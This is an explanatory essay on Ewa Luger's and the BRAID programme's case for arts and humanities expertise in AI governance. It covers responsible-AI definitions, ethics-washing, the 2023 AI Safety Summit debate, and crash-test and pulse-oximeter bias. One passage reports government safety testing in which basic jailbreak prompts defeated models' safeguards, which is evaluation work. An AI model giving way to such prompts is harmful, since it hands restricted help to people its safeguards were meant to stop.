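# Ewa Luger's case for arts and humanities expertise in AI governance

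## Ewa Luger, BRAID and the term responsible AI

Ewa Luger is Professor of Human-Data Interaction at the University of Edinburgh, where she studies how people deal with systems that run on data, often data about themselves. Since 2022 she and the philosopher Shannon Vallor have directed Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a UK research programme. It is funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), the public body that funds British research in fields such as history, philosophy, literature and design. Luger and Vallor argue that making AI responsible requires knowledge from the arts and humanities as well as technical expertise. "Responsible AI" refers to research, rules and practices that aim to make AI morally and politically acceptable. The term has no single agreed definition, so disagreements about who should make AI responsible are partly about what "responsible" means.

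### Career

According to Edinburgh College of Art, Luger took a BA in international relations and politics and an MA in international relations before a PhD in computer science. From 1999 to 2014 she worked for NIACE, a British adult-education charity, as a specialist in digital exclusion, which is the lack of access or skills needed to use digital technology. Much of that work was with marginalised communities. *Ewa Luger*, a profile from her Edinburgh institute, Design Informatics, describes those fifteen years as work in lifelong learning, in which she investigated digital inclusion.

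She then held research posts at Microsoft and at Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, and a fellowship of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI. Between 2016 and 2020 she was also a consultant ethicist for Microsoft Research. Her Edinburgh chair is in the School of Design. She trained in politics and computer science rather than the humanities, and most of her research is in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines. Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI, is a philosopher.

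### Three earlier studies

Three pieces of research from before BRAID, or from its first weeks, show what Luger brought to the programme. The earliest, from 2013, is about consent. Ticking "I agree" amounts to consent only if the customer could understand the terms, and Luger and her colleagues Moran and Rodden tested how readable energy suppliers' terms and conditions were. They used SMOG (the "Simple Measure of Gobbledygook"), a formula that uses the number of long words in a text to estimate how much schooling a reader needs. They found that the language could exceed what a functionally literate adult can be expected to understand.

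The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites the result next to a 2008 estimate that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policies they encounter. The UK business department had commissioned the team to find better ways of presenting such terms, and the team tested its ideas in six online experiments. A readability formula is a crude measure because it counts syllables without testing readers, and a short word can still be legally obscure. But Kang and McCosker (2026), in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, examined the terms of 13 large platforms and again found high linguistic complexity, along with a good deal of non-committal wording.

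For *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016), a study of voice assistants, Luger and Abigail Sellen of Microsoft Research interviewed 14 people who considered themselves regular users of Siri, Google Now or Cortana. They recruited participants through an open call by email and social media, and required at least a month's regular use. The interviews took place by telephone or Skype between November 2014 and February 2015 and lasted 19 to 49 minutes. The participants were nine men and five women aged 25 to 60, and ten of them used Siri.

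People's expectations were far from what the assistants could do. Half the interviewees said they did not know what their assistant was capable of. All the interviewees had learned to adjust their speech when talking to it, dropping words, slowing down and sometimes changing their accent. After a few failures, usually two to six, most gave up on a task for good and used the assistant only for alarms, reminders and the weather. Few would let it place a call, for fear of ringing the wrong person.

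People with technical knowledge expected less of the assistant and blamed the software for these failures, while those without it expected more and tended to blame themselves. One man said it made him feel "really stupid". Luger and Sellen traced part of the trouble to the jokes that designers had built in. All but one of the interviewees had begun by playing with the assistant, and joking replies make an assistant seem to understand much more than it does. Luger and Sellen explained the pattern with two ideas from the design theorist Donald Norman. The "gulf of execution" is the distance between what a person wants done and the actions the system allows. The "gulf of evaluation" is the difficulty of telling what the system is doing and whether it has worked. They advised designers to narrow both gulfs by showing the assistant's real abilities during use, not only when it fails, and to reconsider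 the expectations that humour creates.

Luger and Sellen interviewed fourteen volunteers, mostly British men with iPhones, so the study cannot show how common any of this was. They acknowledge that the sample was skewed. The paper reports no meaningful differences between the genders, yet four of the five women said the assistant could not dependably recognise their voice, a problem the men found less consistent. Five women are too few to establish whether gender made a difference. The assistants are also long out of date. Interviewees complained that Siri could not connect a question about tomorrow's weather with the one they had just asked about today's. The observation about blame depends less on the state of the technology.

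From 2019 to 2022 Luger worked with Bronwyn Jones, also at Edinburgh, on a project with the BBC about whether journalists can understand the AI in their newsrooms. *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'* (Jones, Jones and Luger, 2022) combined an analysis of documents with interviews with 14 BBC journalists. AI was spreading through news production faster than the journalists' understanding of it, and they were filling the gap with "guesswork and imagination". A journalist who does not know how a system picks or ranks stories is badly placed to question its output, and may also report poorly on AI. Jones and colleagues recommended that public broadcasters build understanding among individuals, within organisations and in the wider community, and they framed the problem as sociocultural "rather than solely technical".

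*Intelligible Cloud & Edge AI (ICE-AI) Catalyser Project*, a project poster by Luger and Jones (2022), stated more bluntly that, alongside technical solutions, "any effective response will require social interventions" suited to the legal, professional and ethical duties of the people concerned. They called this a sociotechnical approach, which means judging an AI system together with the people, institutions and setting in which it operates. Their argument rests on a small study of a single broadcaster. The case for the arts and humanities in particular came with BRAID.

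### How BRAID began

BRAID began as Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem, a programme the AHRC announced in May 2022. The AHRC chose the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that works on data and AI, as its partner. The institute had advised the council since 2019, according to its *Programme Director for Enabling a responsible AI ecosystem* (2022). The call for a director, *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*, came from the AHRC's parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and gave the institute a large role. Every bid had to include the institute and set aside at least £288,000 a year for it, and one of its representatives joined the panel that judged the bids. Applicants could come from any discipline, so long as at least half of the proposal fell within the arts and humanities. Two people could share the post.

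Luger and Vallor won it. In announcing the appointment, Edinburgh College of Art described a £3.5 million programme and printed a statement from each of them. Vallor said that the development of AI must be "guided by more than technical acumen". Luger said that good practice already existed but "it is rarely connected to the sites where innovation and change happen", by which she meant industry and policy, for example. The programme's later name, BRAID, refers to bridging divides like this one. The programme uses "divides" to mean the barriers between disciplines, between sectors such as universities, companies and government, and between experts and the publics whom AI affects.

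The published sums for BRAID vary because they cover different things. The £3.5 million was the directors' own budget for three years. The AHRC held further money for about 20 fellowships and about five "demonstrator" projects, which are larger trials of responsible AI in a working setting. Luger and Vallor put the whole investment at £8.5 million in their 2023 launch essay, *How the arts and humanities are crucial to responsible AI*. In early 2024 the AHRC added £7.6 million for a second phase, according to UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*. That brings the total to £16.1 million, slightly more than what has become the usual figure, the £15.9 million given in the University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* (2024). For comparison, the council that funds engineering and physical sciences put £80 million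 into nine AI research hubs on the day the AHRC confirmed BRAID's second phase.

Older accounts have the programme ending in 2028. The current dates, in UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, which the funder updated in October 2026, are October 2022 to May 2029. The BBC's research and development arm is now a partner beside the Ada Lovelace Institute. BRAID has four stated aims:

1. to learn from the "first wave" of responsible AI work what stands in the way of a mature and effective field;
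2. to bring the arts and humanities more fully and centrally into that field;
3. to encourage more honest and diverse public conversation about a positive, humane vision for AI, beyond the reduction of harm;
4. to widen access to responsible AI knowledge in the UK and show its value in concrete settings, through policy work, fellowships and demonstrators.

The third aim goes beyond the funder's own definition. UKRI describes responsible AI as developing and using AI in ways that "address ethical concerns and minimise the risk of negative consequences". A company could meet that standard by preventing damage, without asking what its product is good for. Luger and Vallor want that question considered too.

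### Where the term came from

The term "responsible AI" has a precursor in European research policy, where policymakers and academics developed an approach called responsible research and innovation in the early 2010s. It became prominent through the European Commission's Horizon 2020 funding programme, launched in 2014. Its main principle was that researchers, companies and citizens should work together throughout a project so that the results fit society's needs and values. Four habits were meant to achieve this: anticipating consequences, reflecting on one's own assumptions, including the people affected, and changing course in response to what they say. *Unravelling Responsible AI* (Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2025) treats responsible AI as this general approach applied to one technology. Responsible AI also drew on AI ethics. A 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines from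 around the world found that responsibility was among the five principles they most often shared, though they rarely defined it.

Definitions of responsible AI remained scarce as the phrase spread. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues reviewed existing reviews on the subject. They searched four academic databases for work published between 2013 and May 2024, found 555 papers, and kept the 12 systematic reviews that met their standards. Five did not define responsible AI. The others used it as a synonym for ethical or trustworthy AI, as one component of those, or as a broader term that included them. Twelve reviews is a small sample, and the search left out papers that use the term "machine learning" but not "artificial intelligence". However, an earlier survey they cite had a similar result, with five of 254 papers addressing the definition.

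They also distinguished five senses of "responsible". Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans. Responsibility could mean that somebody answers for a wrongful refusal, that the bank accepts a duty to society for as long as it runs the system, or that its engineers followed a recognised set of principles when they built it. Some writers mean that staff and customers know how to use the system properly. Others mean the professional or commercial motives that lead people to follow the principles. Two people can therefore both call for responsible AI and want different things from the bank. It might do well on the third sense and fail badly on the first if its engineers followed the principles but rejected applicants had nobody to appeal to.

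The term "responsible AI" is also misleading because it seems to make responsibility a property of the machine. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues cite Vallor's view that responsibility is a relation between parties, not a feature of an agent, and suggest that "AI made responsibly" would mislead the public less.

The confusion over words raises the question of who gets to choose them. The Bennett School (2023), a centre for public policy at Cambridge, called the definition "contested and context-sensitive" and argued that a wider range of people should therefore help to shape it. It pointed out that industry builds almost all of the most advanced models and produced 91% of the benchmarks that researchers use to measure progress. BRAID's *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2025), a landscape study by Fabio Tollon and Vallor, traces the history of these competing meanings.

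### Ethics-washing

Vague terms are easy to use for ethics-washing, a word modelled on "greenwashing" that means using ethical language to cover for conduct that does not change. A company might publish AI principles, appoint an advisory board and sponsor a conference, while the people who decide what to build and sell carry on as before. The company gains a better reputation, and perhaps an argument that it needs no binding regulation because it already regulates itself.

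Several of the reviews on responsible AI that Reyes-Cruz and her colleagues examined describe frameworks as too abstract to act on, and one reports that most frameworks come from private companies. Reyes-Cruz and her colleagues think the term "responsible AI" has become "somewhat of a buzzword", and they want both incentives and penalties to prevent superficial adoption.

However, an organisation can fall short of its principles without intending to deceive anyone. The BBC published principles for its machine-learning systems in 2019. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, a later study based on 22 expert interviews, found structural and organisational obstacles that kept the BBC's commitments to transparency and explainability from becoming everyday practice. Outsiders cannot tell from published principles alone whether an organisation is trying and failing or only pretending. Evidence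 that the principles changed a decision would be a better guide, but outsiders seldom see it.

The difference matters for BRAID because its fellows work with partners that include Microsoft, Luger's former employer, and because the 2022 call listed greater public "trust and acceptance" of AI and faster adoption among the results the AHRC hoped for. A programme with those goals could make products seem more respectable without improving them. However, the call required applicants to explain how they would build public trust "where it is justified".

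## Why Luger says AI governance needs the arts and humanities

Luger made her case for the arts and humanities jointly with Vallor, in the essay that launched BRAID in 2023. The essay begins with the political problem of power and later turns to which kinds of knowledge AI needs.

### The argument of the 2023 essay

Luger and Vallor describe today's AI systems as mathematical tools, not minds. The tools find useful patterns in data made by intelligent people, so any intelligence they show is borrowed. They can already work out the structure of proteins, write poems and produce computer code. For Luger and Vallor, that makes AI a vast new "social power", comparable to the written word or the steam engine. The rest of their argument does not depend on AI lacking a mind, since a system that really did think would be at least as powerful.

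Luger and Vallor think a power as great as AI has to meet two conditions. People must build values such as justice, honesty and care into each new technology, because these values do not carry over from earlier ones by themselves. The people subject to the power must also share in governing it. Luger and Vallor support this second condition with political history, arguing that democratic societies decided some centuries ago that nobody can justify power that is opaque, unconstrained, unaccountable to those under it and held by a few over many. Suppose a council uses a model to choose which families to investigate for benefit fraud, and cannot tell the families why it chose them. Even if the model were accurate, the council's power over them would fail this test.

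Luger and Vallor use "responsible AI" to mean AI that is "morally and politically legitimate as a source of social power", a more demanding definition than the funder's.

Luger and Vallor also argue that modern schooling separates humane knowledge (of values, history, culture and ideals) from technical capability (how to design, make and maintain things). Children learn to see their future on one side or the other, and society treats moral, political and creative judgement as "soft" skills. They see the creative arts as the only remaining link between the two sides, and a fragile one. They cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who warned half a century ago of a widening gap between technological power and responsibility. They conclude that AI needs moral and political wisdom brought "deep into the heart of technology", where the people who have it seldom work.

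The political half of this argument is stronger, since few people would defend unaccountable power in the abstract. Luger and Vallor support their claim about the split in education by citing Jonas and making a general observation, but they give no figures on what AI engineers have studied. They also mention people who crossed the split, such as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who opened a serious discussion of designers' responsibilities in the 1970s, and the philosopher James Moor, who asked in 1979 whether there are decisions computers should never make.

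They close with Ada Lovelace, who compared Charles Babbage's planned computer with a loom that weaves flowers and leaves. They say her understanding of weaving helped her see what the machine could do. But Lovelace had both technical and craft knowledge, so her example supports educating people in both more directly than it supports adding a humanities scholar to a team of engineers.

### Disciplines, sectors and publics

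Luger and Vallor believe that divides between disciplines, sectors and communities may be the greatest obstacle to responsible AI. They attribute these divides to clashing vocabularies, methods, incentives, norms and cultures of practice. Their short essay gives few examples, but BRAID's June 2025 landscape study includes several.

Vocabulary is a large part of the divide between disciplines. Moral and legal philosophers have worked out in detail what makes someone responsible for an outcome, while companies and governments use the word "responsible" loosely. In BRAID's study, Tollon and Vallor describe a wide gulf between these uses. They add that researchers on responsible AI have comparatively neglected the arts, with some exceptions. One is *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), in which Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler mapped everything behind a single Amazon Echo speaker, from the mining of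 its materials to its disposal. It is now in the permanent collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York, and teachers use it in class.

Another is Mimi Onuoha's *The Library of Missing Datasets* (2016), a set of filing cabinets full of empty folders. The labels name data that people might need but cannot find, such as publicly available gun trace data. An engineer checking a dataset for errors would have no reason to notice that these other datasets are missing.

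Luger stressed the divide between sectors when she took up the post. Incentives help explain why good practice seldom spreads from one sector to another. Tollon and Vallor imagine the head of a product team who can win promotion only by rushing a system to market over the team's safety objections. The executives above her gain only if the share price jumps. Even if everyone on the team meant well, the company would still release a harmful product.

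In December 2020, for example, Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its ethical AI team, after a dispute partly about a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google's executives said the paper fell short of the company's research standards, while Gebru and her co-authors said the company disliked its conclusions.

BRAID's fellowships try to bridge this divide by placing researchers with partners who set them a problem. According to Edinburgh Innovations, the university's commercial arm, Microsoft Research asked how to create joyful and empowering experiences with AI, Inter IKEA asked how a company's culture affects its use of AI, and the Scottish Parliament asked how to help its members respond to AI.

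The third divide separates experts from the publics whom AI affects, many of whom never use the product in question. According to Tollon and Vallor, no company's principles or toolkits aligned the release of generative AI with the interests of artists, designers and writers. In February 2025 artists released a silent album to protest the use of their work. In their 2023 essay, Luger and Vallor rank the knowledge of affected communities above every other kind that responsible AI requires. They write that others often neglect this knowledge "until it is too late".

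### Why BRAID speaks of an ecosystem

The AHRC had already used the word "ecosystem" in the title of its 2022 call, and Tollon and Vallor defend the metaphor. An ecosystem depends on flows between communities that need one another, so a blockage in one place harms the rest. For example, research on biased hiring software might never reach a regulator. Tollon and Vallor are concerned with the health of the people and other living things that AI affects, and explicitly not with the health of AI itself. They note that the British government, the OECD and the European Commission use the same metaphor, but concede that its popularity is not a conclusive argument for it.

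The ecosystem metaphor describes companies, regulators and citizens as interdependent parts of one system, which can obscure how unequal they are and who is to blame when something goes wrong. This is awkward for a programme whose founding argument is about power. Tollon and Vallor do name particular decisions. Google DeepMind, Meta, Twitter/X and Microsoft disbanded responsible AI teams as the race in generative AI began, and in February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI weapons. The language of balance and health is a poor way to describe these choices by identifiable companies.

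Tollon and Vallor draw seven lessons from the "first waves" of responsible AI since 2017:

1. AI is many technologies that change quickly, so fixed frameworks and toolkits are not enough, and somebody has to monitor systems after release.
2. The communities that AI affects must take part, including people who are not users.
3. Narrowly technical approaches do not work.
4. Responsible AI cannot last without public trust, which has to be earned.
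5. Good intentions are not enough without the right incentives and systems of accountability.
6. Responsible AI must deal with political, economic, environmental and cultural forces as well as ethics and law.
7. Responsible AI is an ecosystem to tend and cannot be solved like an engineering problem.

These are the considered judgements of two researchers inside BRAID, based on a reading of history. The fifth lesson is also hard to reconcile with the essay's diagnosis of a split in education. If incentives override the good intentions of engineers, they will override those of philosophers too. Google had access to knowledge of the risks when it dismissed Gebru, because her team was there to supply it.

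### What the arts and humanities add

Social scientists and lawyers also study AI, so the case for the arts and humanities has to identify what they add. Tollon and Vallor argue that social science can "tell us where we are with AI", while the arts and humanities help people decide where, and how far, they want to go. They also say that law is necessary but distinct from ethics. If a hospital replaced its night nurses with a chatbot, researchers could survey patients to find out whether they minded, and a court could decide whether the hospital had broken the law, but neither would settle whether the patients' care had lost something valuable.

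That division of labour is too simple. Historians spend much of their time describing what happened, and legal and political theorists argue about what ought to happen. Luger's studies of voice assistants and newsrooms relied on interviews, a standard social science method. The question of what design lacks hardly arises for BRAID, because its funder also supports design.

John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives a fuller answer. His essay *The Role of the Arts and Humanities in Thinking about Artificial Intelligence* opened a 2021 series from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which later became a BRAID partner. He argues that the most basic contribution of these fields is to show that AI's development depends on human choices, not destiny. A historian can point to nuclear power, which people could have developed differently or used for other ends. Every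 such choice rests on values, even if the people making it don't notice.

Tasioulas thinks scientists, officials and companies already share a poor ethical theory. His example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that the right act is the one that best fulfils people's preferences overall, a view Tasioulas calls preference-based utilitarianism. He objects that adding up preferences can override an individual's rights, and that some preferences are racist or sexist.

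He proposes instead an ethics based on pluralism, procedures and participation. Pluralism means that there are many values and no formula for trading them off. To explain why procedures matter as well as outcomes, he compares two uses of AI. A cancer patient mainly wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a machine makes it. But a defendant sentenced by a machine could lose something important even if the sentence were fairer than a human judge's, because a machine cannot answer for its decision. He argues that participation matters because a good life consists in doing things. Putting an antidepressant in the water supply might leave everyone content, but nobody would have achieved anything.

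Most of this is philosophy, and a philosopher could argue it without drawing on the arts. Tasioulas admits that philosophy has often been too formal and systematic, and thinks it has much to learn from history, classics and fiction. Vallor replied to him in the same series and welcomed his case that AI should follow humane ideals as well as human interests.

Alison Powell, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, gives more weight to imagination. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Otherwises, and the contribution of the arts and humanities to ethical AI* (2021), she argues that the humanities let people picture alternatives to the present arrangement. Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *The Dispossessed*, for instance, sets an anarchist planet beside a capitalist one and shows the failings of both. Powell would also replace Tasioulas's "procedures" with "practices". Procedures are set by people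 with power and can be applied to someone who plays no active part, whereas practices are what people do to make sense of their world.

Powell's research project, JUST AI, also mapped ten years of academic papers on AI and data that used ethical terms. The papers came from law, geography, anthropology, health, English and history, among other fields, and she concluded that the conversation was already much bigger than many people expect. This complicates Luger and Vallor's statement that voices from the arts and humanities are often excluded, since scholars in those fields were publishing on AI ethics well before BRAID. They may have lacked readers in other fields. Powell's remedy is to translate between groups already in the conversation, which is close to BRAID's.

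Hemment, Kommers and colleagues (2025), in *Doing AI Differently*, want more than translation. They want the humanities to shape how engineers design AI, as an "integral, rather than supplemental" part of the work. The Alan Turing Institute published this white paper, according to *Doing AI Differently*'s university record, in July 2025. Its central idea is a "qualitative turn". Older AI systems mostly produced numbers, whereas language models produce text and images, which are the kind of thing humanities scholars study. There is no answer key for what a patient's account of an illness means, so ordinary benchmarks break down. Hemment and colleagues propose "interpretive AI", which would present several defensible readings where current systems tend to give one. (*Interpretable* AI is a different project, which aims to make a model's inner workings understandable.)

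*Computational Hermeneutics* (2026), named after the theory of interpretation, proposes that evaluators of AI systems repeat their tests over time, involve people as well as machines, and measure the cultural context along with the model's output.

Hemment and colleagues call their plan high-risk because much of interpretation is hard to formalise. Some of their evidence is weak. They attribute the competitive performance of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to the humanities scholars in its technical teams. But in *Why the Humanities must shape the future of AI*, Hemment and Kommers say only that the company hired humanists, which does not show that the hiring improved the models. The white paper also describes model performance as stagnating, but progress since then has been fast, so the case for interpretive AI has to rest on what current designs do badly.

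The idea can at least be tested. UKRI's *Shaping AI design through the humanities* asks for working prototypes that measurably improve how AI systems interpret meaning. It also warns that better interpretive AI could enable targeted manipulation, large-scale cultural appropriation and the displacement of curators. UKRI offered up to five grants, with £780,000 for British teams and C$1 million for Canadian ones. The projects had to begin before October 2026 and can run until April 2028.

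### Is the challenge technical?

Using AI responsibly is partly a technical challenge. Luger and Vallor write in their 2023 essay that it is "not a technical or scientific challenge; it is a moral and political one", which is false if taken literally. Suppose a parliament decides, after exemplary public debate, that no AI system may give instructions for making a weapon. Whether developers can make a model obey that rule, and whether an inspector can tell if it does, are technical questions. Meeting the demand that power should not be opaque also depends partly on whether anyone can explain what a model is doing.

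The best reply is that the sentence is about what people are trying to achieve, which technical work cannot settle. Tasioulas's sentencing example supports this, since engineers could make the machine judge more consistent every year without answering whether a court should use one. The rest of the essay also fits this reading, as Luger and Vallor call for engineers' expertise and include machine learning specialists in their own team. But this reply weakens "not technical" to "not only technical". The weaker claim is true and is enough for their purpose, but it leaves open how much of the work belongs to engineers and how much to the arts and humanities.

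### From values to scholars of values

The importance of values does not imply that people who study them should help to govern AI. Everyone has values, and a professor of ethics has no mandate from voters. Scholars also disagree about ethics. Tasioulas rejects the utilitarianism he finds in Russell, but many academics defend utilitarianism, so a company could choose a philosopher who would give the advice it wanted. In *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, a later version of his essay, Tasioulas criticises experts who turn political judgements into "questions of purely technical expertise". A panel of ethicists could similarly turn them into questions of ethical expertise.

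Luger and Vallor's defenders have a good answer to part of this objection. Engineers who choose what a system should optimise are already making ethical choices. Keeping philosophers out does not make those choices neutral, because they still depend on whatever theory the people making them happen to hold. A scholar can point out the assumption behind a choice, explain how similar choices turned out and describe the alternatives, without claiming any authority to choose between them. On this view, humanities expertise helps other people deliberate, which is consistent with how highly Luger and Vallor rank the knowledge of affected communities.

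Tasioulas accepts that this answer requires the arts and humanities to become more democratic themselves. He describes one attempt, a public day on Aristotle and AI in Athens in June 2024, where about 500 people heard philosophers, computer scientists, entrepreneurs and the Greek prime minister. The later recommendation to hold an annual summit on AI ethics in the city, however, came from a committee of experts that advised the prime minister on AI and included Tasioulas.

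The answer does not address incentives. DeepMind set up an ethics unit in 2017 to bring in experts from the humanities and social sciences, and Tollon and Vallor now list the company among those that have disbanded responsible AI teams. Scholars who depend on a company's goodwill can lose their place when its priorities change. Their advice would have lasting force only if a regulator, a law or a contract obliged the company to respond to it.

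## Whether AI safety can be left to technical experts

In autumn 2023, Vallor and Luger used their argument about power to criticise Britain's preparations for the first global AI Safety Summit in an essay for the Edinburgh Futures Institute, *A shrinking path to safety*. The university's media record dates the essay to 15 November, but they refer to the summit, held on 1 and 2 November, as still to come.

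The government had announced that the summit would focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the stronger ones that may follow. Three days later the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new team inside the technology department, published its first progress report. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, introduced an advisory board drawn mainly from AI research and national security. He promised to hire AI researchers "at start-up speed" and asked more technical organisations to join.

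Vallor and Luger accept that the government needs "a great deal of technical AI expertise", but they object to relying on it alone, which they call a narrowly technical approach. The dispute is also about how much of the effort should go to other kinds of expertise, though they do not propose a proportion.

### The argument from past failures

Vallor and Luger argue mostly by analogy with older technologies. They write that engineers with narrow knowledge designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies for the average man, and that women died in the resulting cars at "vastly higher rates". The designers of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, failed to ensure that the devices were accurate on dark skin. They add that nobody can design a safe laboratory for dangerous pathogens without knowing what mistakes people make when they are tired.

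They also argue that mixed teams of computer scientists, social scientists, philosophers, designers and civil society groups developed almost all of the most effective tools for AI safety. Their examples are red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and algorithmic auditing (checking its outputs for errors and injustice).

Vallor and Luger also object to the summit's goals. The government wanted to prevent "significant harm" and to keep advanced AI aligned with "our values and intentions". They ask who decides which harms are significant, and whose values count. The summit left out existing systems that it classed as low-risk, and they ask for whom the risk is low. They doubt that safety should always come first. Rousseau warned that people can live peacefully even in dungeons, and a government could make AI safer by giving up justice or civil liberty.

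In BRAID's landscape study, Tollon and Vallor later gave three more general reasons why narrowly technical approaches fail:

1. Specialists who look only at a system lose sight of its setting. A tool that works for an imagined average user can badly harm people who are unlike that user, as Tollon and Vallor say has happened repeatedly in facial recognition, predictive policing and hiring.
2. Technical evaluators favour harms they can count, such as deaths and property damage, over injustice or psychological damage. If they wait until there are enough cases to measure, they may also act too late.
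3. Many technologists believe that AI will follow a certain course whatever people do. Tollon and Vallor think this belief is false and makes leaders passive. They point to the environmental movement, in which film-makers, writers and artists worked alongside scientists, and credit it with setting off later advances in clean energy.

### The case for hiring technical experts first

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the technology department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to take the job. A government with so little expertise cannot check what a company tells it about a model. Hogarth warned that companies would end up "marking their own homework". His hiring plan therefore served one of Luger and Vallor's own aims, making powerful people answer to others.

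Hogarth did not treat the course of AI as fixed either. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said that nobody in government could get AI right. Hogarth answered that this "cannot be true" if society is to cope with the pace of progress, and he set out to change that.

The right proportion of technical staff also depends on who is already there. The British government had plenty of lawyers, economists and policy advisers, so adding an AI researcher helped more than adding another of them. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the Taskforce found persuading such researchers to join its hardest task, because companies offered much higher pay, prestige and the chance to learn. By September, it had gathered people with more than 50 years of combined frontier experience. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years.

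Some dangers are also found only when a technically skilled person looks for them. After the summit the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In April 2024 its staff tested publicly available models on hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the strength of their safeguards. They found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, could defeat the safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Models have become far more capable since then, which makes such tests more important. It also makes Vallor and Luger's description of the summit's horizon as "speculative" and long-term much less accurate now than when they wrote it.

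The institute did not consider its tests sufficient. Hogarth wrote in the same report that many risks "won't be inherent to the model" but will come from its use in a given context, and said that the government would launch a programme on society's resilience. Tollon and Vallor made the same point about context a year later, as the first of their three.

### Women in car crashes

Vallor and Luger's claim about cars is out of date where deaths are concerned. *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022), written for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, analysed American crashes between 1975 and 2019, using vehicles with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom had died. Because both had the same type of protection and went through much the same impact, the researchers could estimate how much a person's sex changed the risk of death.

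| Model years | Women's extra risk of death compared with men's | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–2009 | 18.3% | ±1.2 points |
| 2010–2020 | 6.3% | ±5.4 points |
| 2015–2020 | 2.9% | ±9.8 points |

The researchers could not distinguish the gap from zero in the newest cars, though they had too few cases to rule one out. Even the 18% gap in older cars hardly justifies "vastly higher".

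Part of the raw difference between the sexes comes from the cars they drive and the crashes they are in, rather than their bodies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found that women were 20–28% more likely than men to die in a given crash after adjusting for speed and other factors. But IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021) reports that women more often drove small, light cars and were more often in the vehicle that was hit. When the researchers compared similar frontal crashes, most of the gap disappeared. In the underlying study, *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, women's odds of a serious injury other than to the limbs were nearly equal to men's (0.98 times), but women were still more than two and a half times as likely to suffer a moderate leg injury.

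More recent research also shows that the remaining gap between women and men is mainly in injuries. Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, examined 150 combinations of injury and crash type. Women had significantly higher odds in 39 and men in none. In frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 46% higher than men's, but deaths did not differ significantly in any crash type. The largest difference was in foot and ankle injuries, for which NHTSA puts women's extra risk in frontal crashes at 128%.

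Statisticians, engineers and injury specialists did most of the work of measuring and narrowing this gap, with support from regulators. According to Noh and colleagues, American regulators added female dummies to the standards for frontal and side crashes, and the government's safety ratings used them in all tests from the 2011 model year. Seatbelts and airbags improved over the same period, so nobody can say how much the dummies contributed. IIHS's *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* warns against expecting a new dummy to close the rest of the gap.

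The car example supports testing on more kinds of people and making manufacturers pass the tests. It also shows that somebody has to ask whose body the engineers treat as standard, but it doesn't support a particular role for the arts and humanities.

### Pulse oximeters

The oximeter example is stronger. The device shines light through the skin and estimates oxygen from the colour of the blood, so skin colour can affect the reading. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of oxygen in arterial blood. At the University of Michigan, when the oximeter gave a fairly reassuring 92–96%, the true figure was below 88% in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% from White patients, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). In a larger group from many hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%.

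Sjoding and colleagues could not say which models were at fault because, as *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* points out, they combined devices from several manufacturers. A later review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, judged the difference between Black and White patients likely to be real, but found too little evidence to conclude firmly how much it had worsened Black patients' treatment.

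Bickler and colleagues had already reported the fault in healthy, dark-skinned volunteers in 2005, but the finding had little effect on practice. Amy Moran-Thomas, an anthropologist at MIT, became interested in oximeters when Covid reached her family. She found the neglected studies and wrote about them in the Boston Review. Sjoding read her essay before starting his study, according to the Salem Reporter, though his team had also noticed odd readings in their patients.

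Moran-Thomas, whose first degree was in literature, says in MIT News' *Bridging medical realities in the study of technology and health* that she starts from patients, families and nurses "rather than beginning with engineers and doctors". This is close to what Vallor and Luger have in mind. Physiologists had the measurements for fifteen years before someone from another field made their importance clear. However, anthropology is usually classed as a social science, so the example supports interpretive research more clearly than it supports the humanities. The physicians' numbers were also indispensable. Tollon and Vallor worry about harms that are hard to count, but this one became hard to ignore once somebody had counted it on a large scale.

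Manufacturers have been slow to respond. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, that they test oximeters on a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reported that researchers later searched the FDA's summaries of approved devices for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 used any of these terms, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. The FDA's new draft advice, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), is not binding either, so manufacturers will remain free to ignore it regardless of which experts wrote it.

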